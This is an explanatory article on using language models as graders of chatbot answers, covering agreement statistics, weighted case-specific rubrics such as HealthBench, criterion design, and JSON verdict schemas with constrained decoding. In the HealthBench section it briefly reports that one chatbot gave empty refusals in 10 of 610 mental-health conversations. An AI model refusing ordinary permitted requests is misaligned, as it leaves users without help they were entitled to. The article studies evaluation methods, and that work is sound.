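# Language models as graders of chatbot answers: criteria, verdict formats, strictness and failure modes

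## What a language-model judge is and how its accuracy is measured

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. It became common in 2023, mainly because the two older ways of grading free text, comparing it with an answer key and asking people to grade it, both work poorly on chatbot answers. The answer being graded is called the candidate answer, and the judge's decision about it is called the verdict.

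### Why string matching and human grading fall short

A program can mark an answer by comparing it, character by character, with a stored correct one. This works for answers like "B" or "17" but fails on most longer answers and some short ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a question whose stored answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A strict comparison marks the correct reply "the FBI" wrong. A looser rule that accepts any text containing "FBI" makes the opposite mistake, because it also accepts "it was not the FBI".

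Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. String matching is enough if the set has one member, but a point made in ordinary language has too many paraphrases to list. Test designers have often used multiple choice to avoid this problem, but a model can learn to pick the right option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to do this, and it scored 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a well-known test of truthfulness, where guessing gives 50%.

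String matching agrees poorly with human marking, even on short answers. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, marked 1,288 short answers to reading-comprehension questions by hand and correlated their marks with automatic ones. Exact matching reached a correlation of only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect. F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, reached 0.40, and the best of three judges reached 0.85. None of one chatbot model's answers in the hand-marked sample matched the key exactly. These mismatches often came from small differences, such as "93.5%" where the key had "93.5". For open-ended questions, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found no use for BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of overlap with a reference text, which they considered ineffective.

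People can judge the substance of an answer rather than its wording, but they are slow. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from each occupation compared pieces of work side by side, and the average comparison took over an hour. The design called for nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, which is 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, for every model tested. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time, but OpenAI still recommends using the experts.

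### What a judge receives and returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the basic set-up as a formula:

evaluation ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to evaluate, C is the context (mostly the prompt), ⊕ joins the two into one text, and P is the language model, which generates a continuation of that text. The grading standard can therefore come only from the prompt or from the model's training. Much of the difference between good and bad judges comes from what people put into C.

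A language-model judge's task can be very simple. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific documents, the judge receives the question, a correct answer and the candidate answer, and returns one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Five different models judge each answer independently, and the majority verdict decides the result.

A judge of customer-service conversations needs more information. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the judge reads the service agent's instructions (which include the company's policy), the customer's goal, the available tools and the whole conversation. If a rule-based checker has recorded which tools the agent used, the judge gets that record too. It returns a category for the outcome (success, partial, failure, or one of two kinds of justified non-completion) and scores from 1 to 5 for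 qualities such as communication. The company's policy is an example of source material, the documents or data that a candidate answer is supposed to respect.

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, uses one of the more elaborate judges, which can open the candidate's spreadsheets and slides, look at the rendered pages and run code on the files. The judge receives the original task and a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Each criterion is one statement about an answer that the judge marks as met or not met. MKA has about 71 criteria per task, all case-specific. Because each one states the value or property to look for, the judge does not receive the files that the candidate worked from. For every criterion, it returns a pass or fail, a justification and the files it relied on.

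### One answer or two, with a reference or without

All three of these judges look at one answer at a time, which Zheng and colleagues call single answer grading. The alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly, since 10 chatbots make 45 pairings and 20 make 190. But single scores can miss small differences between answers, and they may shift when a newer model replaces the judge. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that judges align better with people when they compare answers than when they score them.

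Pairwise comparison can miss false statements, though, because it ranks two answers without establishing that either is acceptable. An answer with an invented citation can win if the other answer is worse. Gu and colleagues describe a four-option format that partly fixes this by splitting ties into "both good" and "both bad".

The judge can also be given a reference answer to compare the candidate with. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, each with the answers shown in both orders, for 20 trials. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced that to 6. When they had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then included its solution in the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3. In at least one of the failures, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked it separately, but was misled by the wrong answer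 it was judging.

Twenty trials is a tiny sample, but Chandak and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. When DeepSeek-V3 judged answers to competition maths problems, its chance-corrected agreement with the true marks was 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. A model several hundred times smaller, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 0.97 with a reference. When two frontier models judged answers to science and general-knowledge questions without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct.

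This remedy works only for some questions. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single correct answer, which removed more than half of their material. A question to a chatbot about how to contest a parking fine could have a dozen good answers that share little wording or even content.

### Origins and present uses

Two works from 2023 established the usual way to measure a judge's accuracy. In one of them, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. In the result that became famous, which leaves out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%.

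In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had the judge fill in a form. The prompt defines a quality such as coherence, and the model writes its own steps for assessing it, then enters a score from 1 to 5. Models tended to enter the same number repeatedly, often a 3, so Liu and colleagues averaged all five scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. On news summaries, the result had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.165 for a version of ROUGE. Their GPT-4 judge also scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when human readers preferred the human-written summaries, and Liu and colleagues warned against training models on such scores.

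Both judges and their figures are long out of date, but the use of judges has spread. Benchmarks such as MKA, which has 14,284 criteria, rely on a judge for marking. In product monitoring, *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a system that scores live chat responses and suspends a model when its scores drop too far, and the judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) marks transcripts from a coffee brand's ordering agent as pass or fail on three qualities. Developers also train models on judges' scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large body of work that uses rubric verdicts as rewards on tasks where no program can check the answer.

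### Counting a judge's mistakes

To measure a judge, someone needs a set of answers with trusted verdicts, normally from people. The judge can then go wrong in two directions. A false pass is a verdict more favourable to the answer than the correct one, and a false fail is a verdict less favourable than the correct one. The plain percentage of agreement lumps the two together, and it has a worse problem, which an invented example shows. Suppose a judge and a human each mark 100 answers:

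| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, or 80%. But both pass most of what they see, so they would often agree even if the judge never read a word. If each passed 80% of answers at random, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a chance agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds that:

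kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This judge's kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance lowers the MT-Bench agreement figures. Random voting would give about 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them, so the 85% agreement without ties becomes roughly 0.70 and the 66% with ties becomes roughly 0.49. The second figure is close to the 0.48 that *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judges, gives for "85% agreement".

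Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on good items and the accuracy on bad items, so chance level for yes/no verdicts is 0.5. The judge in the table passes 70 of the 80 good answers (0.875) and fails 10 of the 20 bad ones (0.5), for a balanced accuracy of 0.69. A judge that passed everything would also score 80% on plain agreement, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 and its kappa 0.

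Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for this measure in *Balanced Accuracy* by comparing two real judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. One judge missed 20 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the other missed 36 and raised 69. The second judge has higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most of the responses were harmless, but the first has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

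They also show that a weak judge understates the difference between two chatbots' failure rates. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1), which is 0.375 for the judge in the table. If one chatbot gives bad answers 30% of the time and another 10%, the gap measured with this judge will be 7.5 percentage points instead of 20.

One weakness of kappa is that, unlike balanced accuracy, it depends on the mix of good and bad answers. If the same judge still fails half the bad answers and an eighth of the good ones, but only 4% of the answers are bad, agreement rises to 86%, balanced accuracy stays at 0.69, and kappa drops to about 0.17. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its validation table because its human labels are heavily lopsided. Collot and colleagues object to kappa more broadly because it measures consistency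 between two raters, when the aim is accuracy against the truth. Their objection is fair where a truth exists, as with an invented court case. For matters of taste, kappa seems more appropriate because the human label is just another opinion.

An agreement figure should be reported with its kappa or its mix of labels. SciEGQA's panel of five matched human markers on 92% of 200 answers, with a kappa of 0.80. Singh and colleagues report 96.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.91 for MKA, on a sample from which they had removed some easy passes to keep the labels balanced. The human experts in that study agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, probably largely because the criteria state the expected value.

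### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is a specific claim, such as a source, rule or figure, that is invented but presented as fact. Researchers more often use "hallucination", a looser term. Liu and colleagues, for instance, use it for generated text that does not match its input, which would include garbled facts as well as invented ones.

Suppose a shop's policy allows returns within 30 days with a receipt, and a customer asks about a coat bought on 3 March. The policy has no section 4.2 and no restocking fee, so a chatbot that replies "under section 4.2, a 10% restocking fee applies" has fabricated a rule. If it explains the 30-day limit correctly but never mentions the receipt, it has made an error of omission, because the customer may be refused a return even though everything the chatbot wrote is true. If it quotes the policy accurately but concludes that the period ends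 on 25 March, it has made an error of reasoning, because 30 days after 3 March is 2 April.

Many judges don't separate these kinds of error. Under SciEGQA's prompt, the judge must reject an answer that contradicts the reference, leaves out required information or introduces a substantive error, and it labels all three "incorrect". Patwardhan and colleagues list hallucinated data and miscalculation as separate faults in their account of why experts rejected work. The different kinds of error also need different checks. A judge can find the wrong date by redoing the sum, and the missing receipt by checking the answer against a list of what it should contain. To fail "section 4.2" with any confidence, it needs the policy itself, because a made-up clause can read exactly like a real one.

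## How a judge grades against case-specific criteria

A judge needs information about what a policy contains to fail an answer that invents a policy clause, and case-specific criteria are one way to supply it. Someone who knows the right answer to a question lists the facts a good answer should state and the errors it should avoid. A generic rubric instead uses the same criteria, such as helpfulness, clarity and accuracy, for every question.

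Each criterion carries a weight, positive if meeting it is good and negative if it describes a fault. The judge decides, for each criterion, whether the answer meets it. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total positive weight:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) defines the judge's only task as a function M(x, y, r), which takes the question x, the answer y and one criterion r, and returns 1 or 0. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal exam answers, recommends leaving the addition to ordinary code because language models sometimes add incorrectly.

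Negative weights count in the numerator of the score but not in the denominator. A perfect answer therefore scores 1 no matter how many possible faults the list contains, and a bad answer can score below 0.

### A worked example

Suppose a hotel charges a fee for cancelling within 48 hours of arrival, and its policy has no exception for illness. A guest who falls ill the day before arriving asks the hotel's chatbot about the fee. The hotel has three criteria for this question:

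- States that cancelling within 48 hours costs a fee (+5)
- Sends the guest to the front desk (+3)
- Invents a waiver, clause or deadline (−8)

The positive weights add up to 8. Answer A confidently promises that the hotel will waive the fee "under section 7.3" and says to tell the front desk. Answer B states the fee rule, says it finds no waiver for illness, and refers the guest to the desk. Answer C does the same but adds that refunds arrive within five days, a deadline that isn't in the policy.

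| Answer | States the fee (+5) | Sends to desk (+3) | Invents something (−8) | Score | Score without the negative criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | not met | met | met | −5/8 | 3/8 |
| B | met | met | not met | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| C | met | met | met | 0/8 | 8/8 |

Without the negative criterion, C would get full marks even though both of the judge's verdicts on it would be correct. The false pass would come from the list of criteria, so a better judge would not prevent it.

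The size of the penalty matters too. If the penalty is w points, C scores (8 − w)/8. An answer that only says "please ask the front desk" scores 3/8, so C ranks below it only if w is more than 5. With a penalty of 3, C would score 5/8 and beat an unhelpful answer that contains nothing false. Choosing the weight means deciding how much correct content can make up for an invention, and with a penalty of 8, no amount can.

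Rewarding the absence of the fault, with a criterion such as "Invents nothing" at +8, produces different scores from penalizing the fault. The positive weights would then add up to 16, and both C and a blank page would score 8/16. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a set of reusable criteria for health answers, words some criteria as the absence of a fault ("The answer does not recommend inappropriate antibiotic use") and others as the presence of one ("Includes unsafe, conflicting or potentially harmful advice"). *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which grades summaries of clinical evidence and deducts points for fabricated citations, has a test that would expose the problem. It sends every criterion to the judge with an empty answer and requires every verdict to be "not met".

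### HealthBench

The best-known real example is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with criteria written by physicians and weighted from −10 to +10. According to *Health-SCORE*, 262 physicians contributed over 11 months.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used HealthBench to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The criteria include "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" (+7) and "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" (−8). The 3,474 overviews had a median of 12 criteria each, and about 30% of the criteria were negative. Most criteria were specific to one conversation, but 6,152 of the 41,180 were instances of 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations.

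OpenAI's standard judge for HealthBench is GPT-4.1. It receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and it returns an explanation followed by a true-or-false field called "criteria_met". *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reused the judge's prompt word for word on 610 conversations about mental health.

A negative criterion describes a fault, so the prompt has to make clear that "met" means the answer has that fault. *RubricHub* (2026) uses the same wording, which directs the judge to report whether the criterion is met "and not whether the response is good or not". In one of its examples, a user asks about smoking, the chatbot rightly warns against it, and the criterion describes an answer that "fails to give the user accurate information". The correct verdict is "false", because the answer doesn't have that fault. The negative criteria in *LexRubric*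 (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, sometimes also describe what a good answer would contain, so its prompt includes a further warning to ignore that description and look only for the fault. If a judge took "met" to mean that the answer was good in the hotel example, answer B would drop from 8/8 to 0/8.

HealthBench scores each conversation with the formula above, averages the results, and limits the average to between 0 and 1. Because the limit applies only to the average, a harmful answer with a negative score lowers it more than a zero would. The three hotel answers average 0.125 under this rule, but they would average 0.33 if each negative score counted as zero.

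Answers can also lose points for omissions. Flathers and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal in 10 of the 610 conversations, and these refusals scored near or below zero. An empty answer can score below zero only if it meets a negative criterion, presumably one that begins "fails to…". Such a criterion would fail the empty-answer test, although the physicians may have wanted the deduction here.

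The scores depend on both the chatbot and the judge. Flathers and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from 20 chatbots. The overall mean was 0.524, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores averaged 0.077 higher and Claude Haiku 4.5's averaged 0.045 lower. The three judges still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.92. A HealthBench-style score is therefore much more useful for comparing chatbots under one judge than as an absolute mark.

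OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 as a judge against 60,896 verdicts by physicians on 29,511 answers, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.709. For each label, "met" or "not met", F1 combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. (The F1 for short answers in the previous section compared shared words instead of verdicts.) When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 answers, they got 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians against one another.

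So GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed among themselves, though their own agreement was not high. More importantly, the check covered only the 34 consensus criteria, whereas 85% of the criteria in the set that Agnoli and colleagues graded were case-specific. Singh and colleagues found high agreement on MKA, which suggests that case-specific criteria may well be easier to judge, but MKA covers professional tasks rather than medical advice.

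*GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench doesn't explain why one criterion matters more than another or formally link its criteria to medical evidence. Some of this is unavoidable, because a weight is a judgment about importance, but it means outsiders can't tell whether a criterion weighted +7 should have been weighted +4.

### What makes a criterion checkable

Chen and colleagues call a criterion atomic when the judge has to decide "whether" rather than "how much". In practice, such a criterion covers one fact that a reader can see in the answer, and it states the expected value. Suppose the hotel had written "Understands the cancellation policy and explains it politely". An answer can be polite and wrong, so neither verdict would fit. The judge can't observe understanding, only statements. The judge would also have to find the policy elsewhere, because the criterion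 doesn't state it. "States that cancelling within 48 hours of arrival costs a fee" avoids all three problems.

Many criteria that read well fail this test. Dhole and colleagues give the example "appropriately recommends urgent care", which leaves the judge to decide what is appropriate. Two judges who disagree about that will produce different scores from the same rubric.

*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) lists the elements that a document must contain instead of using words like "usefulness". A summary of a legal case, for example, has to identify the cause of action, the statutory or constitutional basis and the remedy sought. The same list serves all 100 cases in that task, and an expert's summary of each case provides the expected values. For each element, a model extracts the relevant content from the expert's summary and the candidate's summary, and the judge compares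 the two. This avoids writing new criteria for every case, but someone still has to write the reference summaries.

A judge can also pass an answer as free of errors and then find an error when the criterion describes it. Some of the conversations that Agnoli and colleagues used had a general criterion that the answer contain no factually incorrect information, and GPT-4.1 judged that 93.4% of the overviews met it. In 2,065 cases the physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to watch for, and GPT-4.1 found that claim in 22.2% of the overviews. Among overviews that had passed the general check, it found the named claim in 28%.

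In *Rubric Is All You Need*, Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) compared specific and general criteria for marking student programs. On 150 solutions to algorithm problems, the marks from an ensemble of models correlated with human marks at 0.83 when the rubric was specific to the problem and at 0.56 when it was general. On 80 scripts from a Java exam, the correlation was 0.90 with either rubric. Pathak and colleagues think this is because the prompt also contained a reference solution, which most of the exam scripts resembled. The algorithm problems allowed several different approaches, so a single solution helped less there. Advice to a hotel guest seems closer to the algorithm problems in this respect.

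By these standards, the hotel's negative criterion is badly written, since it covers waivers, clauses and deadlines at once. It is that broad because nobody can list in advance everything an answer might invent. A criterion that said only "Promises a waiver for illness" would have caught answer A and missed answer C. A better version would be both specific and closed, such as "Gives any deadline other than the 48-hour one". The judge can check that by reading the answer, and it covers deadlines that nobody thought of.

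Splitting the criterion into three creates a different problem, because the judge may penalise the same error twice. Answer A invents a waiver and a clause to support it, so with −8 for each it would lose 16 points and score −13/8 for what is arguably one invention. German examination law forbids examiners from doing this, as Nagl explains.

Nagl's review also finds that yes-or-no criteria produce better agreement with experts than finer scales. Part of that gain is artificial, because a coarser scale discards information and leaves less to disagree about. Splitting criteria into smaller and smaller pieces does not always help either. Nagl would also keep "not applicable" and "uncertain" separate from "not met". For example, if the hotel's chatbot first asks when the guest is due to arrive, it has not yet had a reason to state the fee rule.

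A weighted sum treats every criterion as independent, but Dhole and colleagues point out that real standards have prerequisites, alternatives and overrides. For example, if a patient is allergic to penicillin, recommending amoxicillin without a warning should outweigh a good deal of sound advice. The researchers had models translate rubrics into small Python programs that can express such rules. On HealthBench questions, the best program picked the better of two answers 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a weak test of the idea, because the programs were based on general criteria such as accuracy rather than the physicians' own lists.

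Adding up points can produce a badly wrong total, as happened in a Polish study that Nagl describes. A judge model marked three model-written rulings from an exam for the public-procurement appeals board, using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. The obvious remedy is to set large deductions for such errors in advance, but the study did not test this.

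### One criterion per call, or all together

A judge can receive the criteria all in one prompt or one at a time, in separate calls. With separate calls, Agnoli and colleagues needed 41,180 calls to grade 3,474 answers, about twelve times as many as with one call per answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) nevertheless describes one criterion per call as the usual set-up, with a written critique before the true-or-false verdict. The main argument for separate calls, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) adopts, is that they stop one impression of the answer from influencing several verdicts.

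The choice of method can change the marks a great deal. Pathak and colleagues tried both methods on the 80 Java scripts, which human graders had marked out of 35. They defined leniency as the average of the judge's mark minus the human mark, as a fraction of the maximum mark. With the whole rubric in one prompt, leniency was +0.08, or about 3 marks too generous. With one criterion per call, it was −0.329, or 11.5 marks too low. The correlation with human marks also fell, from 0.91 to 0.74.

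Their explanation is that a judge with only one point to consider tends to give zero unless the code meets that point completely. The marks were low even though the prompt for separate calls included an instruction to mark liberally. They conclude that a judge meant to mark as people do should see the whole rubric.

That conclusion rests on one exam in one programming language. Pathak and colleagues describe the human marks as fairly lenient, so some of the apparent strictness may have been accurate marking. The two prompts also differed in other ways, since one asked for marks on every line of the rubric and the other asked for a yes or no. The result is good evidence that the method can shift the marks by about 40% of the scale, but weaker evidence about which method is right.

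Putting all the criteria in one prompt has a drawback too, because the verdict on one can depend on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this on HealthBench answers with up to ten criteria each. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, 88.7% of verdicts stayed the same when the criteria moved from separate calls into one prompt, but only 36% of answers kept every verdict. That is roughly what would happen if each verdict changed independently, since 0.887 to the tenth power is 0.30. Random variation does not explain the changes, because repeating the same evaluation gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. Smaller models were less consistent, and with Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of answers kept every verdict.

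Those figures measure consistency, not which set of verdicts was more accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured the accuracy of twelve judges on general criteria such as truthfulness and relevance. When the judges had to write a rationale for each verdict, judging the criteria in separate calls scored 3.0 points lower on macro-F1 than judging them together. Without rationales, the difference was only 0.2 points. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges on images and text, found that GPT-4o, by contrast, did clearly worse when it had to apply all the criteria at once. The effect on other models varied.

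Neither grading each criterion in a separate call nor grading them all in one call is better in general, and the older advice to separate them looks weaker than it did. A judge's accuracy therefore has to be measured with the same arrangement of calls that it will use in practice. Scores from the two arrangements should not be mixed in one comparison.

### Who writes the criteria

Writing criteria takes experts a long time. Ruan and colleagues report more than ten hours of expert effort for the rubric on legal case summaries alone. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark where each item, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time. At that rate, a hotel with 200 common questions would need about 600 hours, which is a reason to consider having a language model write the criteria as well.

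Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how well this works, using 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each question, each covering a single constraint. The annotators saw only the question, so they could not tailor the criteria to either answer. They also included requirements the user had not stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

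On a random sample of 100 pairs, Zhang and colleagues had a Gemini judge and human evaluators pick the better answer, once with the human criteria and once with criteria that Gemini had generated:

| Who judges | With human-written criteria | With generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |
| Human evaluators | 92% | 61% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the Gemini judge with generated criteria did no better than chance on a sample of this size. People scored 92% with good criteria and 31 points lower with bad ones, so most of the lost accuracy came from the criteria rather than the judge. The gap between 83% and 92% gives a rough idea of how much accuracy the judge loses through its own errors in applying criteria.

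On the full benchmark, seven judges were also 22 to 28 points more accurate with human criteria than with criteria they generated themselves. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, so more computation did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with two randomly chosen human criteria per question, compared with 58% with its own full list.

Zhang and colleagues compared criteria generated by five methods with criteria written by humans. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. Some of these may have been reasonable points that the annotators left out, but others rewarded the wrong answer. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to point out that the rate was missing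 and ask for it. The generated criteria checked the arithmetic, so they favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked. Like the five-day deadline in the hotel example, the assumed rate was an invented figure in an otherwise competent answer.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for everyday use. Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without any criteria, most of the judges they tested were near or below 50%. The models that generated the criteria also had only the user's question. A model that is given the hotel's policy is much more likely to write "States that cancelling within 48 hours costs a fee". *GAPS* takes this approach and generates its criteria from clinical guidelines. Nagl lists a Korean bar-exam benchmark for which a model derived the criteria from expert solutions and lawyers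 reviewed 27% of the criteria. The judge's scores on that benchmark correlated at about 0.8 with lawyers' scores. Neither example directly compares its criteria with human-written ones, so it is still unknown how much source material would narrow the gap.

Nagl's own proposal is to have a model draft the rubric and require an expert to adopt it. The draft should mark where each criterion comes from, so the expert can see which restate the source and which the model assumed. The rubric is fixed before grading. If someone finds a mistake later, every answer already graded has to be regraded on the criteria that changed. *EvidenceAgentBench* includes a similar check. Its rubric template has a place for a question-specific caveat, which earns no points until a physician confirms it.

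## Verdicts in a fixed schema: what the format guarantees and what it costs

Once the rubric is fixed, a program has to read thousands of verdicts and add up the weights, which it can't do if the judge writes ordinary text such as "The answer more or less meets this". Developers therefore have the judge return a JSON object, a piece of text that pairs field names with values, such as `{"verdict": "met"}`. A schema specifies, in machine-readable form, which fields the object must have and which values are permitted. Developers can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the judge to follow it, or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break it.

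### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then picks one. Constrained decoding intervenes between the two. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, compared six systems that do this, and the process is roughly the same in all of them:

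1. Software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules about which text may follow which.
2. The grammar and the text so far determine which tokens may come next.
3. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and returns to step 2 until the object is complete.

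Suppose the permitted verdicts are "met", "not met" and "cannot tell", and the judge is about to write the first word of its verdict. With invented probabilities, step 4 looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| partly | 0.40 | 0 |
| met | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| not | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| cannot | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The judge's most likely word is "partly", but the schema forbids it, so the judge will probably record "met". A reader of the finished object can't tell this verdict from a confident "met".

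The blocking can also distort verdicts, because the software checks one token at a time. Suppose the schema allows only "met" and "not met", but the model would write "met" with probability 0.5, "not applicable" with probability 0.4 and "not met" with probability 0.1. The first token is then "not" half the time, and the schema permits it because it begins "not met". The software then blocks "applicable", so the judge has to finish with "met" and records "not met" half the time. If the software could discard "not applicable" as a whole answer, "not met" would come up only one time in six. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found distortions of this general kind. Using labels that begin with different words avoids this particular distortion, as does adding "not applicable" to the schema.

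### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Asking for JSON in the prompt changes only the model's input, so the model can still write anything. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested object somewhere in their output, but only a few consistently returned the object and nothing else. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left off the closing bracket.

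Someone then has to write a program to extract the verdict. The program in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) strips formatting marks, takes the first stretch of text between curly brackets and corrects the field names, because the judge may write "classification" instead of "label". *SLMJury* (2026) tries six patterns in turn. As a last resort, it checks whether "correct" or "incorrect" occurs last in the text, so a judgment ending in "I can't call this correct" would count as a pass.

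Some judges rarely need such repairs. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a judge made 486,620 grading calls and returned valid JSON in at least 99.99% of them.

A setting that is supposed to enforce a schema may not do so. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tests this by asking in the prompt for output that contradicts the schema and checking which the model follows. With one of Google's settings, the output followed the schema in all 20 ordinary requests but in none of the 20 sent as a batch. *ClaimDB* (2026) warns that some software frameworks only imitate enforcement by telling the model to submit its final answer through a tool, an instruction the model can ignore.

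### A schema for the hotel's verdicts

The hotel from the previous section could use this schema, with one criterion per call:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "criterion_id": {
      "enum": ["states_fee", "sends_to_desk", "other_deadline"]
    },
    "evidence": {"type": "string"},
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "verdict": {"enum": ["met", "not met", "cannot tell"]}
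  },
  "required": ["criterion_id", "evidence", "reasoning", "verdict"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

"Enum" lists the only values a field may take, and the last line forbids extra fields. Answer C told the guest that refunds arrive within five days, which isn't in the policy. For the criterion "Gives any deadline other than the 48-hour one", the judge should return something like this:

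```json
{
  "criterion_id": "other_deadline",
  "evidence": "refunds arrive within five days",
  "reasoning": "The answer gives a five-day deadline for refunds.",
  "verdict": "met"
}
```

If the last value were "not met", the object would be just as valid, and answer C would get full marks. The schema limits which words can appear in the verdict field, but it doesn't ensure that the verdict is true or that it follows from the line above. A judge in *Agreement Without Alignment* explained why an answer failed a criterion and then marked the answer as passing.

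A model can also fill a required field with useless content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, describes a small model that had to write an email as part of a task. The object was valid and had every required field, but the email body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

The evidence field should contain a quotation from the candidate answer, so a program can search the answer for it and reject the verdict if it isn't there. This simple check catches invented quotations, but not misreadings of real ones. It also can't help when a criterion is not met because the answer leaves something out, since there is nothing to quote.

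JSON can fit its schema and still contain many wrong values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues had 21 models extract facts from documents into JSON. Nearly all of the objects fitted their schemas, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right when the source was ordinary text, and 23.7% when it was a meeting transcript. Their strict scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the answer key had "American". But some of the errors were additions the source didn't support, such as "American country music artist" where it supported only "country music artist".

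### Why the reasoning comes before the verdict

A model's next token depends on the text before it, so a judge's written reasoning can influence its verdict only if the reasoning comes first. Reasoning written after the verdict may become a justification for whatever the verdict happened to be. Published schemas often put the reasoning first. Those in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, put a "thought" field before the "answer" field.

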